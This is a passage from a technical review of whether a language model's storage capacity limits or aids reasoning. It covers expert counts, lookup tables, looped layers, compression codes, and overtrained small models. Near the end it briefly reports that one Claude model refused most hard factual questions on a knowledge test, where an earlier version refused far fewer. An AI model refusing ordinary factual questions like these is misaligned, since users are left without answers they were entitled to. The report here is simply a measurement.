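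The comparison on fresh text matters most for single-epoch pretraining. In that comparison, extra storage improved predictions on new text, so tighter storage would have made the models worse at their training task. Spare capacity did harm when the text repeated many times, as in the earlier experiments with dense models.

### What counts as reasoning

Researchers disagree about which tests measure reasoning. HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description, is a reasoning test for Jelassi and colleagues but a memorization test for Nakamura and colleagues. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, HellaSwag scores kept rising as they added experts, as did scores on trivia questions. Reclassifying HellaSwag as a reasoning test would therefore change how general their result appears.

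GSM8K is also an imperfect measure, because a model can solve a word problem by recognizing a familiar type and following a stored pattern. Finding paths in new graphs is a better test of a general method, but it covers only a small part of what people mean by reasoning.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *MobileMoE* that mixture-of-experts designs increasingly dominate among the strongest language models. Many of these models reason well, so having a large number of experts doesn't prevent good reasoning.

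But these models also do a lot of computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, seven times the total parameter count of Li and colleagues' largest models. Its training corpus has about 21 tokens per total parameter, close to the ratio at which Nakamura and colleagues' models reasoned best. Models trained to write out long solutions do even more computation on each problem, without extra storage.

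The success of such models is therefore compatible with the idea that reasoning depends more on computation and data than on storage. A direct test would compare DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a dense model of the same total size, trained on the same text. The dense model would need roughly 33 times as much computation per token.

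## Experiments with lookup memory and repeated layers

Adding experts to a model increases its storage but also divides the training text among more sub-networks. Two other designs separate storage from computation more cleanly. A lookup table adds parameters that the model can read with very little computation. A looped model runs the same layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters.

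### A table of short phrases

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) added a table called Engram to two layers of a mixture-of-experts model. At each position in a text, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three. For example, if each word is one token and the text so far ends in "Princess of Wales", Engram looks up "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".

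Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%. That still leaves nearly a quadrillion possible three-token phrases, far too many to give each its own row in a lookup table. Engram therefore uses a hash function, a fixed arithmetic formula, to turn each phrase into a row number. Different phrases can get the same row, so Engram looks up each phrase in eight tables with different hash functions. Two phrases that share a row in one table are unlikely to share rows in the other seven.

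The model joins the 16 rows into one list of numbers, *e*. Since the row numbers don't depend on the rest of the text, the model also computes a gate α between 0 and 1, which controls how much of the retrieved information it uses:

α = σ(*h* · *W*ₖ*e* / √*d*)

new state = *h* + α*W*ᵥ*e*

*h* is the model's current state at that position, *d* is the number of values in it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *W*ₖ and *W*ᵥ are learned weights. The formulas omit some rescaling and a small filter that mixes neighbouring positions. The model reads 16 rows however long the tables are, so larger tables add storage but almost no computation.

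Cheng and colleagues compared three models that trained on the same 262 billion tokens and used 3.8 billion parameters on each token. The first had 72 experts per layer to choose from. The second had 55, plus a lookup table with 5.7 billion parameters that kept its total size equal to the first model's. The third also had 55 experts, but its table had 18.5 billion parameters.

| Test | No table, 26.7 billion parameters | Table, 26.7 billion | Larger table, 39.5 billion |
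|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (varied, mostly reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The gain was 3.0 points on MMLU and 3.4 on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test. The abstract gives the 3.4 figure as the MMLU gain. Scores rose by 5.0 points on BBH and 2.4 on MATH, but by only 1.9 and 0.2 on the two trivia tests.

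The first two models have the same number of parameters, so the gain came from changing the kind of storage rather than the amount. The table may not explain the whole gain, because there were fewer experts to choose from and each one trained on about 31% more tokens. Nakamura and colleagues suspected that too little data per expert had harmed reasoning in their models.

The third model is a better test of added storage because it differs from the second only in the size of its table. It was trained on fewer than seven tokens per total parameter, well below the roughly 20 at which Nakamura and colleagues' models reasoned best. It still scored higher than the second model on BBH and GSM8K, although its programming score was lower. Cheng and colleagues think the larger table needed more training.

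### Why a table might improve reasoning

A transformer often needs several layers to work out what a familiar phrase refers to. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier study of how a model processed "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the model's state at the last word represented Wales as a country. It represented a royal title by the fourth layer and did not represent Diana until the sixth. Cheng and colleagues argue that a lookup table lets the model skip this work and leaves more layers free for reasoning.

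They tested this account by turning the state after each layer into a prediction of the next token. In the models with tables, the early layers' predictions were closer to the final one than in the model without a table. The fifth layer of the smaller Engram model also most resembled about the twelfth layer of the model without a table. But they measured this resemblance at the ends of names, where a phrase table should help most, so the table may save fewer layers elsewhere. In a separate 12-layer model, a single table worked best in the second layer and helped less when they placed it deeper.

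The table may also free attention for more distant text. Cheng and colleagues matched an Engram model to the model without a table on pretraining loss, then gave both the same further training on long texts. On a test of retrieving several facts hidden in a long text, the Engram model scored 97.0% and the other model 84.2%.

None of these tests directly shows that the model used the freed layers for reasoning. But together with the benchmark scores, they make it hard to argue that added storage helps only recall. They also count against the capacity argument's prediction that extra storage weakens reasoning.

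The table itself seems to hold mostly facts. When Cheng and colleagues switched it off in a trained model, scores on factual tests fell to 29% to 44% of their original values, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93%. They drew no conclusion about reasoning, because suddenly removing a part the model relies on can disrupt other abilities.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, did the same to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model whose Engram tables take up 40% of its file. The model's PopQA score fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one gate had a value of 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", so the model relied on the tables much more for the rare title than for the common word. The tests covered only knowledge, so they don't show how much the tables contribute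 to reasoning.

*Lngram* (2026) describes a memory that looks up patterns in the model's internal states instead of its text, and also attributes better reasoning to greater effective depth. Lookup memory doesn't always help. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it in two existing models on biology and chemistry problems. One model answered 53% of questions about laboratory protocols correctly with memory, up from 46% without it, but its score on a test of understanding molecules fell from 63% to 56%.

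### Running the same layers again

A looped model with six layers and four passes does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 24 layers, but has only a quarter as many layer parameters. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), small networks learned invented biographies like those used by Allen-Zhu and Li. Ordinary networks and looped networks with four passes both stored about 2 bits per parameter. This fits the counting argument, since running the same weights again doesn't increase the number of settings they can have.

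Looping made a large difference on Mano, a test of nested modular arithmetic with numbers below 23. The hardest expressions had 24 operations, and the network had to answer without writing out any steps. *CHASE* (Yu, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Mamba, a design that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

| Design | Distinct layers | Passes | Accuracy on the hardest expressions |
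|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1 | 34.8% |
| Transformer | 6 | 2 | 35.1% |
| Transformer | 3 | 4 | 92.2% |
| Transformer | 2 | 6 | 78.0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1 | 37.5% |
| Mamba | 12 | 2 | 38.4% |
| Mamba | 6 | 4 | 59.9% |
| Mamba | 4 | 6 | 99.4% |

Within each design, all the networks in the table did roughly the same amount of computation. Three transformer layers that ran only once scored 11.0%, so the network needed the extra passes. But computation alone can't explain the result, because networks with no shared layers did much worse than the best looped ones.

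Sharing weights across layers didn't always give better results than using separate layers at equal depth. In another task, a network had to find the previous occurrence of the last symbol in a sequence, move to the symbol after it, and repeat this 32 times. One Mamba layer run 12 times and 12 separate layers both reached 99.9%.

Zhu and colleagues also tested questions that combine three stored facts, similar to "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?" but with one more step. In an ordinary network, the fact needed for the second step has to be available in a later layer than the fact needed for the first, so the network may have to store some facts more than once. A looped network can use the same stored facts on every pass. The looped networks learned the task from fewer examples than an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that sharing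 layers narrows the range of solutions that training has to search.

They also prove that one layer, run repeatedly, can work out which points in a graph are connected by a path. Each pass joins the paths found so far, roughly doubling the length the layer can cover, so it can find a path of 64 lines in about seven passes instead of following it one line at a time. The proof uses a simplified transformer whose width grows with the number of points, so it shows that a looped network could do this but doesn't show that language models learn to.

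### Looping in language models

Zhu and colleagues trained language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, using four passes through the layers. On most benchmarks, these models matched ordinary models with four and eight billion parameters. The comparison is loose because other developers trained the ordinary models on different data.

Running more passes than the four used in training didn't consistently help. A version of the larger model trained to write out its reasoning scored 76.4% on a set of olympiad problems with four passes and 39.3% with eight. The model seems to have learned a procedure fitted to a particular number of passes. Extra passes should have done less damage if the layers had learned a step that the model could repeat as often as a problem required.

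Models with shared layers also predicted ordinary text less well than models with separate layers at the same depth. Yu and colleagues trained transformers on 100 billion tokens. A six-layer model had a perplexity of 21.5 when its layers were run once and 19.8 when they were run four times, while a model with 24 separate layers reached 16.4. Repeating the six layers gave about a third of the improvement that 24 separate layers gave.

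In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen and colleagues at Meta measured how this gain changes with the number of passes, *R*. Their formula converts the benefit of looping into an equivalent number of extra active parameters:

extra parameters = *aL*(1 − *e*^(−(*R* − 1)/*b*))

*L* is the number of active parameters in the repeated layers. The constants *a* and *b* set the maximum gain and how quickly the model approaches it. Both increase as the model becomes sparser, so models with more experts gain more from looping and can use more passes. This is probably because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass, so each pass can use parameters that earlier ones did not.

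Chen and colleagues also compared two models trained with the same total computation. The looped model had about half as many parameters and trained on half as much text.

| Test | Ordinary, 2.9 billion parameters | Looped four times, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| GSM8K | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 46.9 | 42.2 |
| TriviaQA | 39.8 | 27.1 |

The looped model roughly matched the ordinary one on reasoning but did much worse on trivia. This fits the result that looping doesn't increase storage, although the looped model probably also recalled less because it was trained on less text. In the smaller experiments where adding experts raised both overall and reasoning scores, adding passes mainly helped reasoning.

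### Sharing only the experts

Layers can also share only some of their weights. In *Tying the Loop*, Jaggi (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models in which each group of four neighbouring layers shared one set of experts. Each layer kept its own attention and router, and the first two and last two layers shared nothing.

In a model with 7.1 billion parameters, tying halved the parameter count while raising the loss only from 2.820 to 2.825. But both versions trained on 15.7 billion tokens, about two per parameter in the full model, so the full model may not have had enough text to make good use of its extra experts. In smaller models trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, tying raised the loss by 0.05 to 0.07. Jaggi attributes the difference to model size, but the amount of text per parameter could also explain it.

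When Jaggi used the saved parameters to give the tied layers more experts, the small models predicted text slightly better than the original models of the same total size. Sharing parameters can therefore make better use of a fixed amount of storage, even for ordinary text.

Layers that share weights don't necessarily run the same subroutine, however. In a smaller experiment with 32 experts per layer, pairs of tied layers drew on the same pool of experts but chose the same top expert for a given token only about 9% to 13% of the time. Making the layers share attention as well raised the loss further, while also sharing the router made almost no difference. Jaggi concludes that tied layers can do different work because their attention is separate.

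### Sharing by design and sharing through training

In all these experiments, the designer decided in advance which weights the network would share. The results show that this sharing can improve reasoning, but not that an ordinary network would learn to share computation by itself.

The arithmetic results suggest that training may not lead an ordinary transformer to a solution based on repetition, even when a good one exists. A 12-layer transformer can do exactly what three layers run four times can do, if its layers contain four copies of the same three sets of weights. Zhu and colleagues generated new expressions throughout training, so memorizing old ones would have helped little. Yet the 12-layer network reached only 34.8% accuracy on the hardest expressions, while the looped network reached 92.2%. Training didn't produce such a solution in the ordinary network within the same budget,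 though longer training or different settings might have.

The arithmetic test also put little pressure on storage. A table of all the sums of two numbers below 23 has 529 entries and takes about 2,400 bits, so even a tiny network can store several copies. A network short of space might be more likely to reuse one copy, but these experiments don't test that.

Looping also forces a network to reuse computation only from one pass to the next. The capacity argument predicts a different kind of sharing, in which a language model uses the same circuit to add up a bill and to work out someone's age.

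## How small trained language models can be compressed

A trained language model may use much less than its full storage capacity. One way to find out how much it uses is to look for the shortest message from which someone else could rebuild the model. If a billion-parameter model can be rebuilt from a billion-bit message, everything it has learned, from grammar to telephone numbers, takes up at most one bit per parameter.

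Quantization and pruning, the usual ways of shrinking a model, don't measure how small it can be compressed. Quantization rounds each weight to fewer bits, often four, and pruning removes the weights that matter least. Suppose a billion-parameter network starts from random weights and trains on ten sentences. The random seed, the training program and the sentences fully describe the trained network, and the sentences take only a few thousand bits. But training has changed weights all over the network, so there is little to prune. Quantizing to 4 bits gives a 500-megabyte file, the same size as if the network had trained on ten trillion tokens.

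Prequential codes describe a model by encoding its training data. Their length doesn't depend on the number of weights, but they include every random detail of the data. If a model learns from a million coin flips that a coin is fair, the code uses a million bits to record the flips. Qiu and colleagues found that for models with 100 million parameters, trained on two billion tokens, the prequential code was longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each.

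### Sending only the choices

Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, leaves out most of this random detail. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network, called the student, and the same random seed. The sender also has a second network, the teacher, which usually trains on real data at the same time. Each step of the student's training works as follows:

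1. The student generates a numbered list of possible training batches. Both sides have the same student and the same random numbers, so both can produce the same list.
2. The sender uses the teacher to choose a batch, with a random rule that makes the choices follow the teacher's probabilities.
3. The sender transmits the number of the chosen batch.
4. Both sides train their copies of the student on that batch.

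The sender never transmits the teacher or the real data. The receiver ends up with the trained student.

Suppose a batch is a single word that completes a weather forecast. The untrained student gives four words equal probability.

| Word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Chance that the sender accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| wind | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
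| fog | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The student's list begins "fog, snow, rain". The sender goes down the list, happens to reject "fog" and accept "snow", and transmits the number 2. The receiver generates the same list and trains on its second word. Over many steps, this rule selects "rain" half the time and "snow" a quarter of the time, as the teacher would.

With a more efficient rule, the expected length of the message is close to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the teacher's probabilities *Q* are from the student's probabilities *P*:

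KL(*Q*‖*P*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) log₂ (*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*))

In this example, the KL divergence of the student from the teacher is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ⅛ × (−1) + ⅛ × (−1), or 0.25 bits, while encoding a word with the student's probabilities takes 2 bits. For a single word, the overhead of writing down a number outweighs the saving. For a batch of half a million words, the message takes about 125,000 bits plus an overhead of at most about 40, compared with a million bits for the words themselves. Once the student agrees with the teacher, further training adds almost nothing to the message.

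Sending a large model this way is impractical because the sender would have to search through about 2^125,000 batches. Qiu and colleagues instead measured the length of the message without sending it, by drawing the student's training text directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. This took about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

One way to shorten the code is to periodically replace the teacher with a copy of the student and train that copy on real data until it is as good as the old teacher. The new teacher usually disagrees less with the student, so its choices take fewer bits to transmit.

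### Larger models, shorter descriptions

For compute-optimal language models, the requential code was about 1 bit per parameter. This is less than a third of the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured when they filled networks with random data, which suggests that the compute-optimal models had unused capacity. But limited training could also explain the low figure, since Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored only about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact.

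Except among the very smallest models, code length per parameter fell as compute-optimal models grew. Larger models, trained on proportionally more text, still had a longer total code length.

Qiu and colleagues also compared models at equal loss. They trained models of different sizes on the same amount of data and measured the length of each model's code when it reached the smallest model's final loss. The code became shorter as the number of parameters increased about a hundredfold. For the largest models, it was well below 1 bit per parameter, which quantization can't reach even in principle. In ensembles of one to eight models, larger ensembles also took fewer bits to reach a given loss.

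The likely reason is that larger models learn more from each token and so reach a given loss after less training, which leaves the sender fewer choices to transmit. The comparison partly reflects computation, because decoding the message includes running the larger student. Qiu and colleagues think the smaller models could plausibly be compressed further if a larger model helped to encode their training data.

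These results are hard to reconcile with the simple capacity argument, which holds that the way to get a compact solution is to use a small network. A large network can also have a short description, and in these experiments short descriptions were easier to find with larger networks. The results also count against one reading of Mitchell's conjecture that engineers may have to constrain networks to make them abstract, since the networks with more parameters needed less information to perform equally well.

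But the length of the code isn't enough to determine whether its bits specify a circuit for addition, a table of capital cities or thousands of narrow heuristics.

The code also describes only the student, which is an imperfect copy of the teacher and learned from its own generated text. An ordinary model trained on real text might contain details that the student never learned. However, the code never gets shorter when the student forgets something, so the finished student may hold less information than the code length indicates.

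### A guarantee based on description length

A short description can also provide a guarantee about new data. There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits a large training set well by luck alone. In 2025, Finzi and colleagues turned this idea into a bound for language models. In the form that Qiu and colleagues use, it holds with high probability and gives the losses in nats:

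loss on new tokens ≤ training loss + *C* ln *V* + (Σ + √2)√*C*

*C* is the length of the model's description, in nats, divided by the number of training tokens (plus a negligible term). *V* is the vocabulary size, and Σ measures how far the loss on individual tokens differs from the loss expected under the model's own probabilities. The bound applies to a slightly altered model that gives every token at least a small probability, because otherwise the loss on a single token could be unlimited.

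Finzi and colleagues described their models by quantizing the weights to 4 bits. At 20 tokens per parameter, this makes *C* about 0.14. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and Σ at 0.3, the loss on new tokens is then guaranteed to be at most 2.1 nats above the training loss, not counting the accuracy lost in rounding. This maximum gap is about as large as a typical training loss. With a description of 1 bit per parameter, *C* falls to 0.035 and the maximum gap to 0.7 nats.

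Quantization also gives the same *C* for every compute-optimal model, because parameters and tokens grow together. With requential coding, *C* falls as models grow, so the guarantee becomes tighter. Finzi and colleagues had expected this because their rough prequential estimates for the Pythia models grew only about as the square root of the number of parameters. Qiu and colleagues found the same trend with a valid code. For their 247-million-parameter character-level text model, the guaranteed gap fell to 0.26 nats.

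The guarantee covers what would happen if each token were drawn again after the same context, so it doesn't directly cover new documents. In single-epoch training, the loss on each new batch already measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on, so the bound is useful mainly because it connects generalization to the length of a model's description instead of its number of parameters.

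Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several epochs on 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the penalty for description length grew faster, so the loss guaranteed by the bound was lowest after about one epoch. In practice, models usually benefit from more repetition than that. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, found that four epochs were almost as good as the same amount of fresh text. The bound correctly predicts that repetition will lead to memorization, but it predicts harm too early.

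### How much there is to learn in a dataset

The length of the requential code also depends on the kind of data. Qiu and colleagues trained models on five billion tokens of several kinds. The code was short for random strings, which contain nothing to learn, and for repeating strings, which contain very little. It was much longer for images and longest for text.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi and colleagues give a formal definition of this learnable content. They consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within a time limit, and look for the one with the smallest total

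|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

This is the two-part code of minimum description length with a limit on computation. For the best program, the first term (the program's length in bits) is called the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

A short program can produce a long string of pseudorandom numbers, so the string has low Kolmogorov complexity, which places no limit on running time. But no fast program can predict the numbers without the secret seed, so the string has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

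Searching through all programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity by training neural networks and measuring their code lengths. Epiplexity made up a tiny fraction of the total information in text, chess games and small images. The images contained the most total information but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of their information was unpredictable detail in the pixels.

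Three experiments by Finzi and colleagues bear on whether more compact models generalize better. In the first, networks trained on chess games written either with the moves followed by the final position or with the position first. Working out the final position from the moves is easy, while inferring the moves from the position is hard. The position-first networks had a higher loss but also higher epiplexity, meaning a longer model description. After further training, they were much better than the moves-first networks at judging which side was ahead and about equally good at chess puzzles. The less compact models therefore transferred better here, though Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee transfer to any particular task.

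Another experiment shows that predicting data can require a more general method than producing them. A program generated sequences of eight symbols using a table of the probability of each symbol following each other one. The network was given part of the table and had to predict the sequence. It learned to use that part and to infer the rest from the symbols so far. The program never had to infer anything, much as in Sutskever's example of a detective novel, whose author may have chosen the culprit before writing it.

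In the experiment with cellular automata, more computation made a compact algorithm worth learning, with no reduction in storage. On rule 54, the descriptions of networks that predicted the final row of cells directly became longer as their computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, a looped network that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly did better, and its description was much shorter. It had probably learned to apply the rule itself, one step at a time.

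### What a model's internal states retain

A model can also compress its input even if the model itself has no short description. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) studied the internal states of language models, which are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a state could drop the exact wording and keep only what helps predict "Canberra". The state would be well compressed, but the weights would still have to store the fact.

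Conklin and colleagues estimated how much information the states contain about the text so far (complexity) and about the text that follows (expressivity). A perfectly compressed state would keep only information that helps with prediction, so its ratio of expressivity to complexity would be 1. According to the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, networks first take in information about both the text so far and the text that follows, then discard what they don't need for prediction.

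The 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model followed this pattern. Its states began to approach the ideal ratio around when its loss started to level off. Across 47 models, those with a ratio closer to 1 also tended to have better average scores on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

This evidence has several weaknesses. Conklin and colleagues could look at only a few neighbouring tokens at a time, because longer passages rarely recur. The exact limit was too hard to compute, so they used a simplified one, and "optimal compression" in their paper means closeness to that simplified limit. They also cite earlier studies of small networks in which the compression phase depended on the type of neuron, or networks generalized without compressing.

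The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model also compressed its states, but the 1-billion-parameter one did not, and it slowly drifted away from the ideal ratio later in training. The smaller model was trained on four trillion tokens, or about 4,000 per parameter. A 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model, trained on about 6,500 tokens per parameter, also did not get close to the ideal ratio. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model compressed better after only about 200 tokens per parameter, while a 6.9-billion-parameter one, trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, was still taking in information when its training ended.

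The developers trained these families differently, so the comparison is rough. But if models compressed their states because they had little storage for a lot of data, the two models with thousands of tokens per parameter should have compressed the most. Conklin and colleagues suggest instead that a model may need a minimum number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity.

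## Small models trained far past the compute-optimal point

The one-billion-parameter OLMo2 model and its SmolLM2 counterpart are extreme cases, but many developers now train small models on thousands of tokens per parameter. Any effects of limited storage should be strongest at these ratios.

### Why developers overtrain small models

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a fixed budget can pay for a large model that trains on little text or a small one that trains on a lot. In 2022, DeepMind researchers estimated the compute-optimal ratio by fitting their scaling law to more than 400 models:

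loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and the rest are constants. The two exponents came out nearly equal. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, this makes the best ratio almost independent of the budget:

*D*/*N* ≈ (*B*/*A*)^(1/α)

If α is about 0.35 and *B* is about 2.85 times *A*, the ratio is 20. DeepMind's Chinchilla followed this rule.

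The compute-optimal rule doesn't account for the computation needed to use the model after training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, no matter how long the model was trained. Llama 3 8B took about 20% more computation to train than Chinchilla, but it needs only about a ninth as much to generate each token. Its predicted loss is only about 0.02 nats higher under the scaling law that Finzi and colleagues list. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also gives the computation saved in use as the reason for training small models so far past the compute-optimal ratio.

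| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1 billion | 4 trillion | 4,000 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 11 trillion | 6,500 |

The case for overtraining is even stronger when a model can try a problem many times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared small models under equal budgets for training and for use. A budget that allows one attempt by a model with 901 million parameters allows about 27 by a model with 37 million. The smaller model, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, got at least one attempt right on 57.9% of simple reasoning questions, compared with 18.4% for the larger model. Fine-tuning the models on particular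 tasks reduced the advantage of overtraining somewhat but didn't remove it.

### What the capacity argument predicts

An overtrained model should lose rare facts before skills. The founding year of a village takes up capacity and almost never helps predict text, while a skill such as addition helps with many different texts.

The weights of a small model trained far past the compute-optimal point should tolerate less rounding, because more of the digits in each weight would carry information the model uses. For the same reason, training it on something new should displace more of what it has already learned.

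Finally, the small model should share more of its computation, so what it learns about one thing should carry over to related things more strongly than in a larger model trained on the same text. This prediction matters most for the argument, because dense storage and selective forgetting could explain lost facts and fragile weights even if the model had learned no shared algorithm.

### Rare facts depend on size

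Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. For each budget, they looked for the model size that did best on knowledge questions and the size that did best on code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning. The best model for knowledge questions had more parameters and was trained on less text than the best model for code.

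The training mixture was about 58% factual text and 20% code, which might have caused the best model size to be larger for knowledge than for code. The researchers tested this by varying both shares at the smallest compute budget. A larger share of either kind of text raised the best model size for that skill, but at equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters than code. They suspect that facts are harder to compress than code.

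Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, directly measured models' knowledge of rare facts. The test has 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out, such as the year a bridge opened. Some ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work.

Li used six models of increasing capability to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200. A question's tier depends on the weakest model that answered it correctly, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B for the first tier to Gemini 3.1 Pro for the sixth. None of the six could answer the questions in the seventh. Li then removed 89 flawed questions, most of them ambiguous, and scored each model by averaging its accuracy across the tiers.

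Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. A tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points overall and about 30 in the fourth tier. It added only 7 points in the easiest tier, where small models already did well, and 2 in the hardest, where even large ones did badly. Larger models therefore recall rarer facts, much as the larger models in Pan and colleagues' work learned about individuals mentioned less often.

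Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation and active parameters for 41%. This fits the other evidence that experts add storage. But Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), who reanalysed an earlier version of the study in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, think the contrast is partly an artefact, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters. In their analysis, the typical error in predicting a model's size was only about 13% larger for active parameters than for total parameters.

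### Skills improve at a fixed size

Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a fixed size rose by an estimated 0.13 points a month. The 95% confidence interval, −0.04 to 0.33, includes zero, so Li did not detect an improvement.

On standard benchmarks, by contrast, small models have improved quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density as

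density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective number of parameters is the size a reference model would need to get the same score. Density is this number divided by the model's actual number of parameters, so a model with two billion parameters that scores like a reference model with six billion has a density of 3. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, about four months after Mistral-7B came out, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched it with 35% as many parameters.

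If rare facts had followed the same law, Li's scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Li also used developers' published scores to estimate the monthly gain on other tests at a fixed model size.

| Test | Models | Gain per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.58 |
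| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

The capacity argument predicts this pattern for facts and skills. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the trend in rare facts stayed flat when they controlled for developer and model family, and when they changed the scoring.

The estimates of closed models' sizes were much less stable. When Sturb and LawrenceC corrected the scoring and removed ambiguous questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li has since revised the method and now gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The 90% prediction interval generally extends by a factor of about 3.2 on either side of the estimate.

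### How far the facts support a storage limit

Open models of known size vary widely in how they score for their size, which is evidence against the idea that they are full. Nemotron-70B has 70 billion parameters but scored like a typical model with 490 billion, and two Llama models of the same size scored like models three to four times larger. Some of this may come from guessing more often, since Li doesn't penalize wrong answers. But if these models really store that much more knowledge, a typical model with 70 billion parameters has plenty of unused capacity.

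The flat trend is better evidence for a capacity limit. Small models have tended to train on more and more text, so if they had spare capacity and lacked only exposure to rare facts, they should have learned more of them. But the extra text may not have contained those facts. Developers now filter web pages more heavily and add more synthetic text, and both changes could leave out the obscure pages where rare facts appear.

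Newer models may also know more than Li's test shows, because it counts a refusal as ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Large models may also have an advantage unrelated to their capacity. Li cites earlier work in which models with seven billion parameters acquired facts more effectively than models with one billion.

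The gains in skills also have several possible causes. One is longer training. Xiao and colleagues assume that the reference model trains on a trillion tokens, so a model that trains on ten trillion gets a higher density even if nothing else about it is better. Developers have also improved their data and their post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and to reason at length. Many train small models on the output of stronger ones, which is called distillation, but this doesn't reliably raise density. When Xiao and colleagues compared distilled and pruned models with the originals, the smaller versions usually had a lower density.

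Whatever the mix of causes, storage capacity had not yet limited skills at these sizes. OLMo-1B, for instance, kept improving on standard benchmarks up to three trillion training tokens, far beyond the 20 tokens per parameter at which Nakamura and colleagues' models reasoned best. But this improvement doesn't show that limited capacity produced the skills, since better data would also help a model with spare capacity.

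### Rounding the weights

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a model's weights after training did more damage when the model had trained on more tokens per parameter. The result seemed to confirm that overtraining fills the weights with useful detail.

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six open projects to 3 or 4 bits and measured how much the loss rose. The models had up to 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens.

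For SmolLM3, the damage from rounding grew quickly at the start of training and then stayed almost level until about ten trillion tokens, or 3,300 per parameter. It then rose sharply when the developers began to lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Most developers do this near the end of training because it reduces the loss.

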